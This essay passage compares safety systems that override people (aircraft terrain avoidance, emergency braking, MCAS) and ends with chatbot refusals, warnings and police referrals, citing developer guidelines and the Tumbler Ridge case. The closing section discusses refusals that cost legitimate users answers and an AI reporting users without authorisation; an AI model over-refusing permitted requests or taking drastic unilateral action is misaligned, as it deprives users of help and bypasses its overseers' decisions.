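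LeClair and colleagues base their proposals on flight tests by Blackbird Aerospace, the company that wrote the report. The company fitted NASA's software to a light aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle, then made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The aircraft avoided the terrain when the pilots recreated real fatal accidents, and the software rarely activated needlessly, even at 500 feet above the ground. The tests also revealed what the report calls critical deficiencies in the software.

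Sixty-one hours of tests are too few to show that the system meets the report's goal of no more than one needless activation per 1,000 hours of cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. Even if there had been none, the tests could have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours. To show with the same confidence that the system meets the goal, the aircraft would have to fly about 3,000 hours without a needless activation.

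Proving that the system does no harm is harder still. LeClair and colleagues distinguish a needless activation, in which the system works as designed but acts too early, from an erroneous one, caused by a fault such as an error in the terrain map. They propose that erroneous activations that create a risk of collision should occur at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. Flight tests can't measure such low rates, so they recommend running many randomly varied computer simulations. These can reveal faults in the logic, but only if the simulated aircraft, sensors and maps fail the way real ones do.

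LeClair and colleagues judge whether the system is worth having overall by its risk ratio, a measure borrowed from systems that prevent aircraft from hitting each other. It is the expected number of collisions with the system divided by the expected number without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, there are 10 that it wasn't designed to prevent, 5 in which it tries to recover and fails, and 1 that it causes. The ratio is 16/100, or 0.16, so the fleet is much safer. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement, but they also demand a much lower rate of caused collisions than of failed recoveries. This agrees with the first tenet, because the passengers in a collision that the system caused would otherwise have landed safely, and saving other people does not make up for the harm to them.

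Two practical problems also remained in 2024. Many autopilot manuals forbid use close to the ground, where the system has to work. Garmin, for example, requires pilots of one Piper aircraft to disengage its autopilot below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on approach. LeClair and colleagues think manufacturers could amend such limits after suitable tests. The second problem is that the pilot needs to recognise a mistaken activation in time to disconnect the system. This is easy in daylight and clear air, even at quite low altitude. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments to find out whether there really is a mountain ahead, and may not have time.

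### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota took inspiration for Guardian from the flight controls of fighter jets. In a modern fighter, the pilot's stick movements go to a computer rather than directly to the control surfaces, and the computer makes thousands of small adjustments a second to keep the aircraft stable. The car news site Carscoops reports that the Toyota Research Institute wanted the same for drivers, with no "discrete on-off switch" between the person and the machine. Under this approach, called "blended envelope control", the driver stays in charge throughout, and the system contributes when it predicts a problem such as a collision.

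Auto GCAS has such a switch, which causes no difficulty when the pilot is unconscious because there is no pilot input to blend with the system's. A driver in trouble is usually awake and often doing the right thing too weakly. Oh and colleagues' racing experiment, which the institute helped to fund, gives some support to blending, since drivers preferred the gradual filter. But blending may make it hard for drivers to tell how much of a successful manoeuvre was their own.

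Guardian began with a three-car crash in California involving one of the institute's test vehicles, which a person was driving. Engineers concluded from the data that an automated safety system could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A single case reconstructed by the developer is a reason to build a prototype, but it is weak evidence of how many crashes Guardian would prevent. Gill Pratt, the institute's chief executive, argued that fully autonomous cars would take a long time to win acceptance and that companies had a moral obligation to use the technology to save lives in the meantime. Driverless taxis have since arrived in several cities, but self-driving systems in cars people can buy still need a driver's supervision, so his argument still applies to most driving.

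### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is much simpler than Guardian and far more common. The car detects obstacles with a camera, a radar or both, and usually warns the driver before it brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, many systems add braking force.

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars that had these systems with those of the same models without them. Cars that only warned the driver had 27 per cent fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, and cars that also braked automatically had 50 per cent fewer. The difference fits the argument for Auto GCAS, because some drivers who are about to crash don't respond to a warning in time.

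A larger study, covering about 98 million vehicles, followed in January 2025. It came from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. Emergency braking has therefore given the least protection to people who never agreed to the risk, although protecting them is the strongest reason to overrule a driver.

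Neither study assigned cars at random, so both compared different drivers. In the earlier model years, many buyers paid extra for emergency braking, and people who pay for a safety feature may drive more carefully anyway. PARTS accounted for mileage by using crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind as a comparison. This corrects for how much people drive but not how carefully, since careful drivers hit fewer cars but still get hit by others. A car that brakes suddenly may also get hit from behind more often, which would make the system look slightly better than it is. Still, differences between drivers are unlikely to explain a reduction of around half that appears in separate studies and across many models.

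### Braking for nothing

In 2022 the US regulator, NHTSA, also opened an inquiry into complaints that Honda CR-Vs and Accords braked suddenly without reason, and in 2024 it widened the inquiry to about three million vehicles. Such complaints show that false braking happens, but they are a poor measure of how often. Most drivers never report a brief jolt, and some may complain when the car braked for a real hazard they hadn't noticed.

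The problem is harder for cars than for fighters, because a driver can often steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and a driver needs 0.9 seconds to swerve 2 metres sideways. At 20 miles per hour, the car can wait until about 0.6 seconds before impact and still stop. By then it is too late to swerve, so braking is rarely unnecessary. At 62 miles per hour, the car has to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact, when an alert driver still has 0.8 seconds to begin swerving. The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 32 miles per hour. Above that speed, a car that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will hit the obstacle, though more slowly. Braking early enough to stop would prevent the crash, but the car would sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes.

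How early a car should brake is the main dispute over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in April 2024. The standard requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. As issued, the standard gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, and NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' main trade association objected that cars would brake long before drivers expected them to, and that vehicles behind would run into them. The association challenged the standard in federal court in January 2025.

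The objection is reasonable for alert drivers with an empty lane beside them, but weaker for distracted drivers, who aren't about to swerve. NHTSA included two tests for false braking, one in which a car drives over a steel plate in the road and one in which it drives between two parked cars. A car that passes both could still brake for shadows or bridges, so the tests set a minimum standard but can't show how often false braking would occur in ordinary traffic.

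### Cars that drive while a person watches

Many cars now combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The industry calls this Level 2, or partial automation. It often uses the same camera and radar as emergency braking, but the driver monitors the software rather than the other way around.

Reversing the roles, so that the car drives and the person supervises, seems to matter. According to the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, IIHS data show that emergency braking works, but there is no clear evidence that adding partial automation reduces crashes. Partial automation could still have a small benefit, which would be hard to detect, and people tend to use it on motorways, which are already safer per mile than other roads. But emergency braking produced a large effect in similar crash data.

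One probable reason is the inattention that Fitts and colleagues warned about, which researchers now call automation complacency. Drivers are more likely to stop paying attention when a system rarely fails. Guy Mangiamele, whose company tests new car technology, said in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system might drive 500 or 1,000 miles before it got something wrong, and that a driver who wasn't ready when it did would be a danger to everyone.

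The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Tesla's system for years. In 2026 he bent down to pick up his phone because he believed the system was on, but it was off, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. This couldn't have happened in the same way with emergency braking, because drivers don't turn that on so they can look away from the road.

Tesla has advertised its system as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road", but it does a different job from Toyota's Guardian. When a guardian system misses a danger, an attentive driver is about as safe as they would have been without it. When a supervised system misses one, the driver may not have been paying attention, because the car had been driving well for an hour. Carscoops also mentions a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and credits her Tesla with stopping her from hitting a pedestrian. The car may well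 have prevented that crash, but if having it encourages her to drive at night, it also helped put the pedestrian at risk.

United Nations rules moved further in this direction in January 2026, when a meeting in Geneva agreed, Vezess reports, that driver assistance systems may start some manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking, without the driver approving each one. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but elsewhere they must hold it and pay constant attention. The system still counts as Level 2, so the driver is liable if a manoeuvre the car started causes a crash.

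Unlike emergency braking, overtaking a lorry is seldom urgent, and the driver could easily approve it first. The rules therefore let the car act on its own where it has the least need to, while still holding the driver responsible. Europe will also find it hard to learn from the change because, according to Vezess, it has no common database of crash reports on automated systems, whereas the United States collects them centrally.

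### Speed assistance

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which acts long before a crash is near. The system reads speed limits from signs or a digital map and responds when the driver exceeds them. Carmakers can choose whether it responds with a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a gentle reduction in speed. The driver can always overrule it by pressing harder on the pedal, or switch it off.

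This fails the test of imminence, because most speeding causes no harm. The argument for it is that waiting can be too late. Suppose a child steps into the road 26 metres ahead of a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres per hour, the car just stops in time. From 60, it hits the child at about 41 kilometres per hour. Emergency braking might react faster than the driver, but it can't remove the extra speed before the child appears. Speeding also endangers other people, and a buzz or a stiff pedal is a small imposition that still lets a parent racing to hospital continue.

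Acting early makes needless interventions far more common, and the system is wrong whenever its map is out of date or its camera reads a sign on a side road. Drivers are then likely to turn it off, as they have done with other aids that act often. In a 2018 study, IIHS researchers checked almost 1,000 cars brought to dealers for service. Front crash prevention was switched on in 93 per cent, but lane-keeping aids and warnings were on in only 51 per cent. A lane system may respond many times on one journey, while a driver can go for years without triggering the emergency brakes. Those cars are now old, and newer lane systems may be less annoying.

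The EU rule requires speed assistance to turn back on every time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes it must switch it off again for each trip.

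## Who has the last word: override and the return of control

Drivers usually lose little protection when they overrule speed assistance, but overruling a system that has stepped in seconds before a crash is much riskier. An override protects people from the system's mistakes, but it also lets someone who is panicking, confused or barely conscious stop a system that is right.

Which danger is greater depends on how often the system and the person are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft system takes over 1,000 times. Of these interventions, 980 are needed to prevent a crash, and the other 20 are mistakes that will cause one unless the pilot cancels them. If pilots cancel 15 of the 20 mistakes but also 1 per cent of the 980 correct interventions, the override prevents 15 crashes and causes about 10. If they cancel 2 per cent of the correct ones, it causes about 20, and the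 aircraft would be safer without it. The override is harder to justify when the system is more reliable. If the system made two mistakes in 1,000, pilots who caught both would still do more harm than good if they cancelled more than about one in 500 of the correct interventions. Designers seldom have figures this precise, because both kinds of error are rare.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the computer has the last word. Airbus airliners since the A320 have hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed in normal operation. The computers prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

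The case for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the computers allow. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too little or stall the aircraft.

The case for soft limits is that the limit may be wrong for the situation. An aircraft diving at angle θ and speed v, and pulling n times the force of gravity g, loses a height of roughly

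v²(1 − cos θ)/((n − 1)g)

while it levels out. At 150 metres per second and 20 degrees, this is about 92 metres at 2.5 g but only 55 metres at 3.5 g. A pilot with 70 metres to spare would hit the ground at the hard limit and might survive by exceeding it. The extra force might bend the wings, but airliners have to withstand one and a half times their limit load without breaking, which here is 3.75 g.

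This argument works for the limit on force, which includes a safety margin that engineers chose, but not for the stall, because a stalled wing produces less lift and a pilot gains no height by going past that point. It therefore makes sense to treat the two limits differently, and the case for a hard limit is stronger for the stall.

Either arrangement is safer than letting a person and a machine work against each other. In 1994 an Airbus A300, an older design without these hard limits, crashed at Nagoya in Japan. The crew accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to continue the landing. They pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, until the aircraft stalled. Airbus later changed the autopilot so that pilots could always override it.

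### A false alarm at 37,000 feet

A hard limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values to the flight computers. These included false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which indicates how close the aircraft is to a stall.

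According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation, the computers compared the readings from all three units and normally averaged the first two. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless another false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. That happened on Flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down.

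The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It had dropped 150 feet by the time it flew normally again, and lost 690 feet in all before climbing back. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 people seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia 50 minutes after the first.

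The pilots could not have seen this coming, because although warnings were already sounding in the cockpit, no message before the first dive pointed to a problem with the flight controls. They recovered because the false command lasted less than two seconds and control came back without their having to find the cause. The ATSB knew of no other case of this design fault changing an A330's or A340's flight path in over 28 million flight hours. It thought a worse outcome very unlikely, but Airbus still rewrote the software. That figure covers only this fault, so it doesn't give a rate for every kind of false intervention.

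### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, even though their pilots had a complete override. The MAX was an older design with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this and, according to Fortune (2020), to make the aircraft feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s.

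MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance between nose up and nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down if the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

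On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Indonesia's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) found that the sensor was 21 degrees out and that the installation test missed the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported some of the faults, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches.

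A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The column shook again, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and height. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS ran for about ten seconds. They then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, though they could not have known that. After they raised the flaps again, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes.

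In one instance, MCAS moved the trim from 6.19 units to 4.67 in six seconds. The captain held his switch for about eight seconds in total and brought the trim back to 6.27, but MCAS started again five seconds later. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The crew didn't fully counter the last few MCAS movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

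Neither the flight manual nor the training had mentioned MCAS. Boeing had also rejected an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to recognise a "runaway stabiliser", hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle if they were on, use both cutout switches and trim by hand. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but the trim stopped every time the captain pressed his trim switch, which made it look less like one.

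The second accident happened after Ethiopian Airlines had received instructions from the United States. On 10 March 2019, just after one of its 737 MAX aircraft took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS ran for nine seconds once the flaps were up, and the captain only partly reversed the trim movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS ran again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them.

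This stopped MCAS, but the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The Independent, citing early official findings, reported that manual trim didn't work because the aircraft was flying so fast. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

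### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and correct it promptly. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't have to deal with a shaking column and conflicting instruments at the same time. Courthouse News reports that US guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Yet according to Fortune, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012 and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic.

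Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named MCAS as the probable cause in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Flightradar24 notes that American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB objected that the aircraft would have stayed controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and used the electric trim properly, according to AirlineGeeks' *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report*.

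The NTSB may well be right about that, but it doesn't excuse the design. Three crews faced this fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed pilots would. Only one crew landed safely, and it had a third pilot to help. A safety case that depends on pilots responding correctly has to account for how they usually respond.

### How MCAS broke the human-first principle

MCAS's first failure was its threshold for intervening. It acted on one sensor's reading even though the other sensor's reading differed by at least 20 degrees, which was strong evidence of a fault. A computer can't determine which of two conflicting sensors is wrong, but it can stop intervening, as Auto GCAS does when it can't confirm its data.

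MCAS also failed to leave control with the pilots. Auto GCAS waits until a pilot's inaction suggests a blackout or disorientation, but MCAS acted against pilots who were awake and repeatedly trimming the other way. Their trim switches overrode it for only five seconds, and it could repeat its command without limit. Its interventions were not minimal in number or total effect, and the pilots didn't know what was causing them.

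The redesign dealt with most of this. Boeing announced that both sensors would have to agree, that MCAS would act only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The FAA said MCAS can't operate if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019). The sensors in both accidents differed by far more than that, so MCAS wouldn't have started. Boeing also promised to add information to the manuals and training.

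The MCAS accidents don't show that Airbus was right about hard limits, because MCAS wasn't a soft limit like those on the 777, which a pilot can overcome by pushing or pulling harder.

### Giving control back

An intervention also needs a safe way to end. The simplest is for the system to return control once the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does after clearing the terrain. This works if the pilot was distracted, but if the pilot is still unconscious, nobody is flying the aircraft. Letting the person end the recovery with a button or a firm movement of the controls helps when the system is wrong, but an unconscious person can't do either. A fixed time limit stops a faulty system from keeping control indefinitely, but it may expire while the danger is still there.

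The remaining option is for the system to keep control until the person is ready, and to stop safely if they never are. Some light aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot cannot take over, but stopping safely is much easier for a car, which can just come to a halt.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes this approach for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Unlike emergency braking, these systems do the driving, so they regularly hand control back to the driver. When the system meets something it can't handle, such as a motorway exit or a fault, it must issue a take-over request with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and shut off any film or game on the car's own screens. Within four seconds, it must escalate the request and, if the car is moving, add a vibration unless there already is one.

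If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this, unless there is a severe fault. The car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane, or on the hard shoulder if that is safer and the car can change lanes by itself. The driver then has to restart the engine before using the system again.

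At 130 kilometres per hour, a car that keeps its speed for the ten seconds covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system therefore has to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. Waiting before braking gives a driver who is slow to respond more time to take over, but it is safe only if the system can still drive on that road without help.

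According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules set limits. The driver can override the system by steering with enough force for long enough, and the required force may depend on whether the driver is paying attention. Braking harder than the system also overrides it. But the system may weaken or ignore an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

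In effect, manufacturers may use soft limits for most of the journey and hard limits in the last seconds before a crash. A hard limit could stop a driver who wakes suddenly from swerving into the next lane. It could also stop a driver from correcting a car that has wrongly detected a danger, just as the captain of Flight 72 was briefly unable to correct his aircraft.

### When an override is usable

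Three conditions follow from these cases. The person must be able to tell that the system is acting. They must be able to stop it in the time available and keep it stopped. And when they are incapacitated, the system must protect them without waiting for them to approve or act.

The time condition is a simple inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm is unavoidable.

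Making the switch easier to reach shortens only the third term. The MAX pilots had switches within reach but mostly struggled to understand what was happening. Some AI laws require a stop button, but it does little for someone who doesn't know when to press it. And when an event lasts two seconds, as on Flight 72, no override is fast enough, so designers have to make false interventions rare, short and weak.

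| System | Can the person tell it is acting? | Can they stop it in time? | Does it work if they are incapacitated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | They feel the effect, but the cause is hidden | Only if they diagnose it and use the cutout switches | Yes, even when it is wrong |
| A330 on Flight 72 | They feel the effect, but the cause is unclear | No, but the command ends within two seconds | Yes |
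| UN lane keeping | Yes, the car must signal | Usually, except just before a crash | Yes, the car stops |
| Emergency braking | Yes, it is obvious | Only with an immediate movement | Yes |

Emergency braking meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet because the driver doesn't have time to find an override in a menu. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from 20 miles per hour in about 1.1 seconds, and from 62 in about 3.5. The override has to be something an alert driver would do anyway, such as steering firmly around the obstacle. Pressing the accelerator is a less reliable signal, since a panicking driver may have mistaken it for the brake.

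Turning emergency braking off for a whole journey, however, fails the third condition, because the driver makes that choice while alert but loses the protection later, when they may be distracted or ill. It also takes protection away from pedestrians, who had no say.

There are still good reasons to let drivers switch off automatic braking. Snow may cover the sensors, or a fault may make the car brake repeatedly for no reason and endanger the vehicles behind it. On the first of the three MAX flights, the cutout switches may well have saved everyone on board. Never letting drivers disable a faulty braking system would repeat Boeing's mistake of assuming that the usual protections will be enough.

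The best compromise is probably to let drivers switch emergency braking off for one trip, through a deliberate step while the car is parked. A warning light would stay on until the system came back on at the next start. A car that detects a fault in its own sensors should turn emergency braking off automatically and tell the driver. A longer shutdown could require a mechanic to confirm the fault. The reset at each start would probably bother few people, since few of the cars the IIHS checked at dealers had the system switched off.

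Switching another system on or off shouldn't also disable emergency braking, which is what happened in Uber's car in Tempe. Under Regulation 157, a driver who turns off the lane-keeping system must still have any emergency braking the car is fitted with.

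## Chatbots: when a conversation justifies refusing, warning or telling someone

A car's emergency brakes respond to measured distance and speed, but a chatbot has only the words someone types, and people in very different situations can type the same words. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller might come from a nurse, a crime novelist, a father whose toddler has just opened the medicine cupboard, or someone who wants to die. The chatbot can't check which of them sent it. It can ask why they want to know, but the person who wants to die has the most reason to lie.

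Silence is hard to interpret too. Auto GCAS can treat a pilot's inaction as a sign of a blackout, but someone who stops typing after a worrying message may have gone to bed, phoned a friend or gone to carry out a threat. The company often never finds out, so it can't count its successes and mistakes the way the US Air Force counts saved aircraft.

A chatbot also answers the same question for many people. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its chatbot Claude should behave. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, Claude should answer, because nearly all of them are curious or want to be safe, and the rest could find the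 information on the product labels. But refusing to help with a weapon that could kill thousands may be right even if only one in a million people asking means harm.

This resembles the formula for braking, with the share of dangerous senders replacing the probability of a crash. It suits refusals because each honest person who is refused usually loses little. It is less useful for deciding whether to send police to someone's home, because one person bears most of the harm from a mistake.

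### From a caution to a call to the police

A company that runs a chatbot can respond to a worrying message in several ways, which differ in how much they interfere and who finds out about the conversation.

| Step | Who else learns of the conversation | Cost if there was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | Nobody | None |
| Add a caution | Nobody | A little time and irritation |
| Refuse all or part of the request | Nobody | The person loses an answer they had a good use for |
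| Point to a helpline or emergency service | Nobody | The person may feel misunderstood |
| Pass the conversation to a human reviewer | Company staff | A stranger reads something private |
| Alert a parent or chosen contact | Someone close to the person | Embarrassment, family conflict, sometimes danger at home |
| Inform the police | The state | Fear, a police record, perhaps an armed visit |

A person can ignore a chatbot's warning or take a refused question elsewhere, but they cannot withdraw a report that has reached the police. Reporting therefore lacks the override that protects drivers from a mistaken system, even though it is the response where a mistake would do the most harm.

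A model can refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called "safe completions", which teaches a model to give a partial or general answer when the full details could be unsafe. The novelist might learn that an overdose of the painkiller kills slowly and that doctors can treat it, without learning the dose. This intervention is minimal in that it changes as little as possible, but the nurse still doesn't get the dose she needs.

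### The developers' rules

The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, include preventing serious harm to users or others, being useful, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI acknowledges that these goals can conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version, including "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and "Do not encourage self-harm". OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

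Neither company wants its model to act as a guardian on its own initiative. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should generally err on the side of a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. The alert sailor would presumably get her route advice and a frank warning about the storm. But when a life is at risk, the constitution says Claude should always be willing to point to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a business using the model has told it to stick to other topics.

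Anthropic also wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action by itself, and for now it largely rules out Claude reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons include that Claude often can't check a claim or consult a colleague, that someone may be deceiving it to provoke an intervention, and that the same mistake could be repeated across many conversations. These are good reasons not to let the model decide whether to call the police, but they don't settle whether people at the company should make that decision.

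According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems look for signs of danger in what users write, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Banned users may appeal.

OpenAI has different rules for self-harm than for harm to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and its 2026 post still describes police referrals only for harm to others. An adult in a suicidal crisis gets sympathetic replies, a helpline number and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help.

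Mill's harm principle is a poor defence of the distinction, because a suicidal crisis can impair someone's judgment so badly that the choice isn't really theirs, and soft paternalism would then allow others to step in. The distinction is better defended on practical grounds, because a police visit may frighten a suicidal person without helping them, and others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they hear about such visits.

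For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the parents, and then the authorities if it can't reach them and harm is imminent. He also wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in fiction. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes principles added to the specification for users aged 13 to 17.

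These rules require an estimate of the user's age, which OpenAI planned to make from how people use ChatGPT. If unsure, it would treat the user as a teenager, so some adults would lose access to legitimate material or have to show identification. Altman considered this a worthwhile tradeoff. The tradeoff is reasonable if the restrictions are mild and an adult can correct the mistake quickly, but requiring identification takes away anonymity from the users who may value it most.

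### Choosing a contact in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI added an option between giving users a helpline number and contacting the police. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that adult users can name another adult for the company to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. The contact has to accept within a week. If the automated system later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. Any alert gives the contact the general reason for concern but no transcript.

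The user agrees to the intervention beforehand, like a driver who switches on a speed limiter in the morning. The user's agreement is weaker than the driver's, because users can remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis. Being able to do so protects people whose contact has become abusive or whom the system keeps misreading. A larger problem is that the feature works only for people who set it up while they were well, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name.

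### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. Two of the victims were her mother and a sibling, and the others died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier without telling the police.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, says the shooter described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT in June 2025. An automated system flagged the descriptions, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some urged the company to call, according to Israel National News, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had banned the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". Canadian police confirmed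 that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

1News (2026) reported that the threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's artificial intelligence minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Planning is a narrower test than risk, because someone can be dangerous without having told a chatbot who they will attack or when.

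O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a case can qualify for referral to the police even if the user never discusses the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

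It is unclear whether the new criteria came before or after the shooting. O'Leary said OpenAI had worked on them with outside experts "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company didn't answer when it was asked for a date. If the change came before February, a second review of accounts banned under the old criteria might have caught the shooter's account. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the request for such a review came only after the attack.

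The ban achieved little. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says she kept using ChatGPT through various accounts after the ban. Closing the first account did not alert anyone who could have checked on her, and OpenAI could no longer follow what she wrote there.

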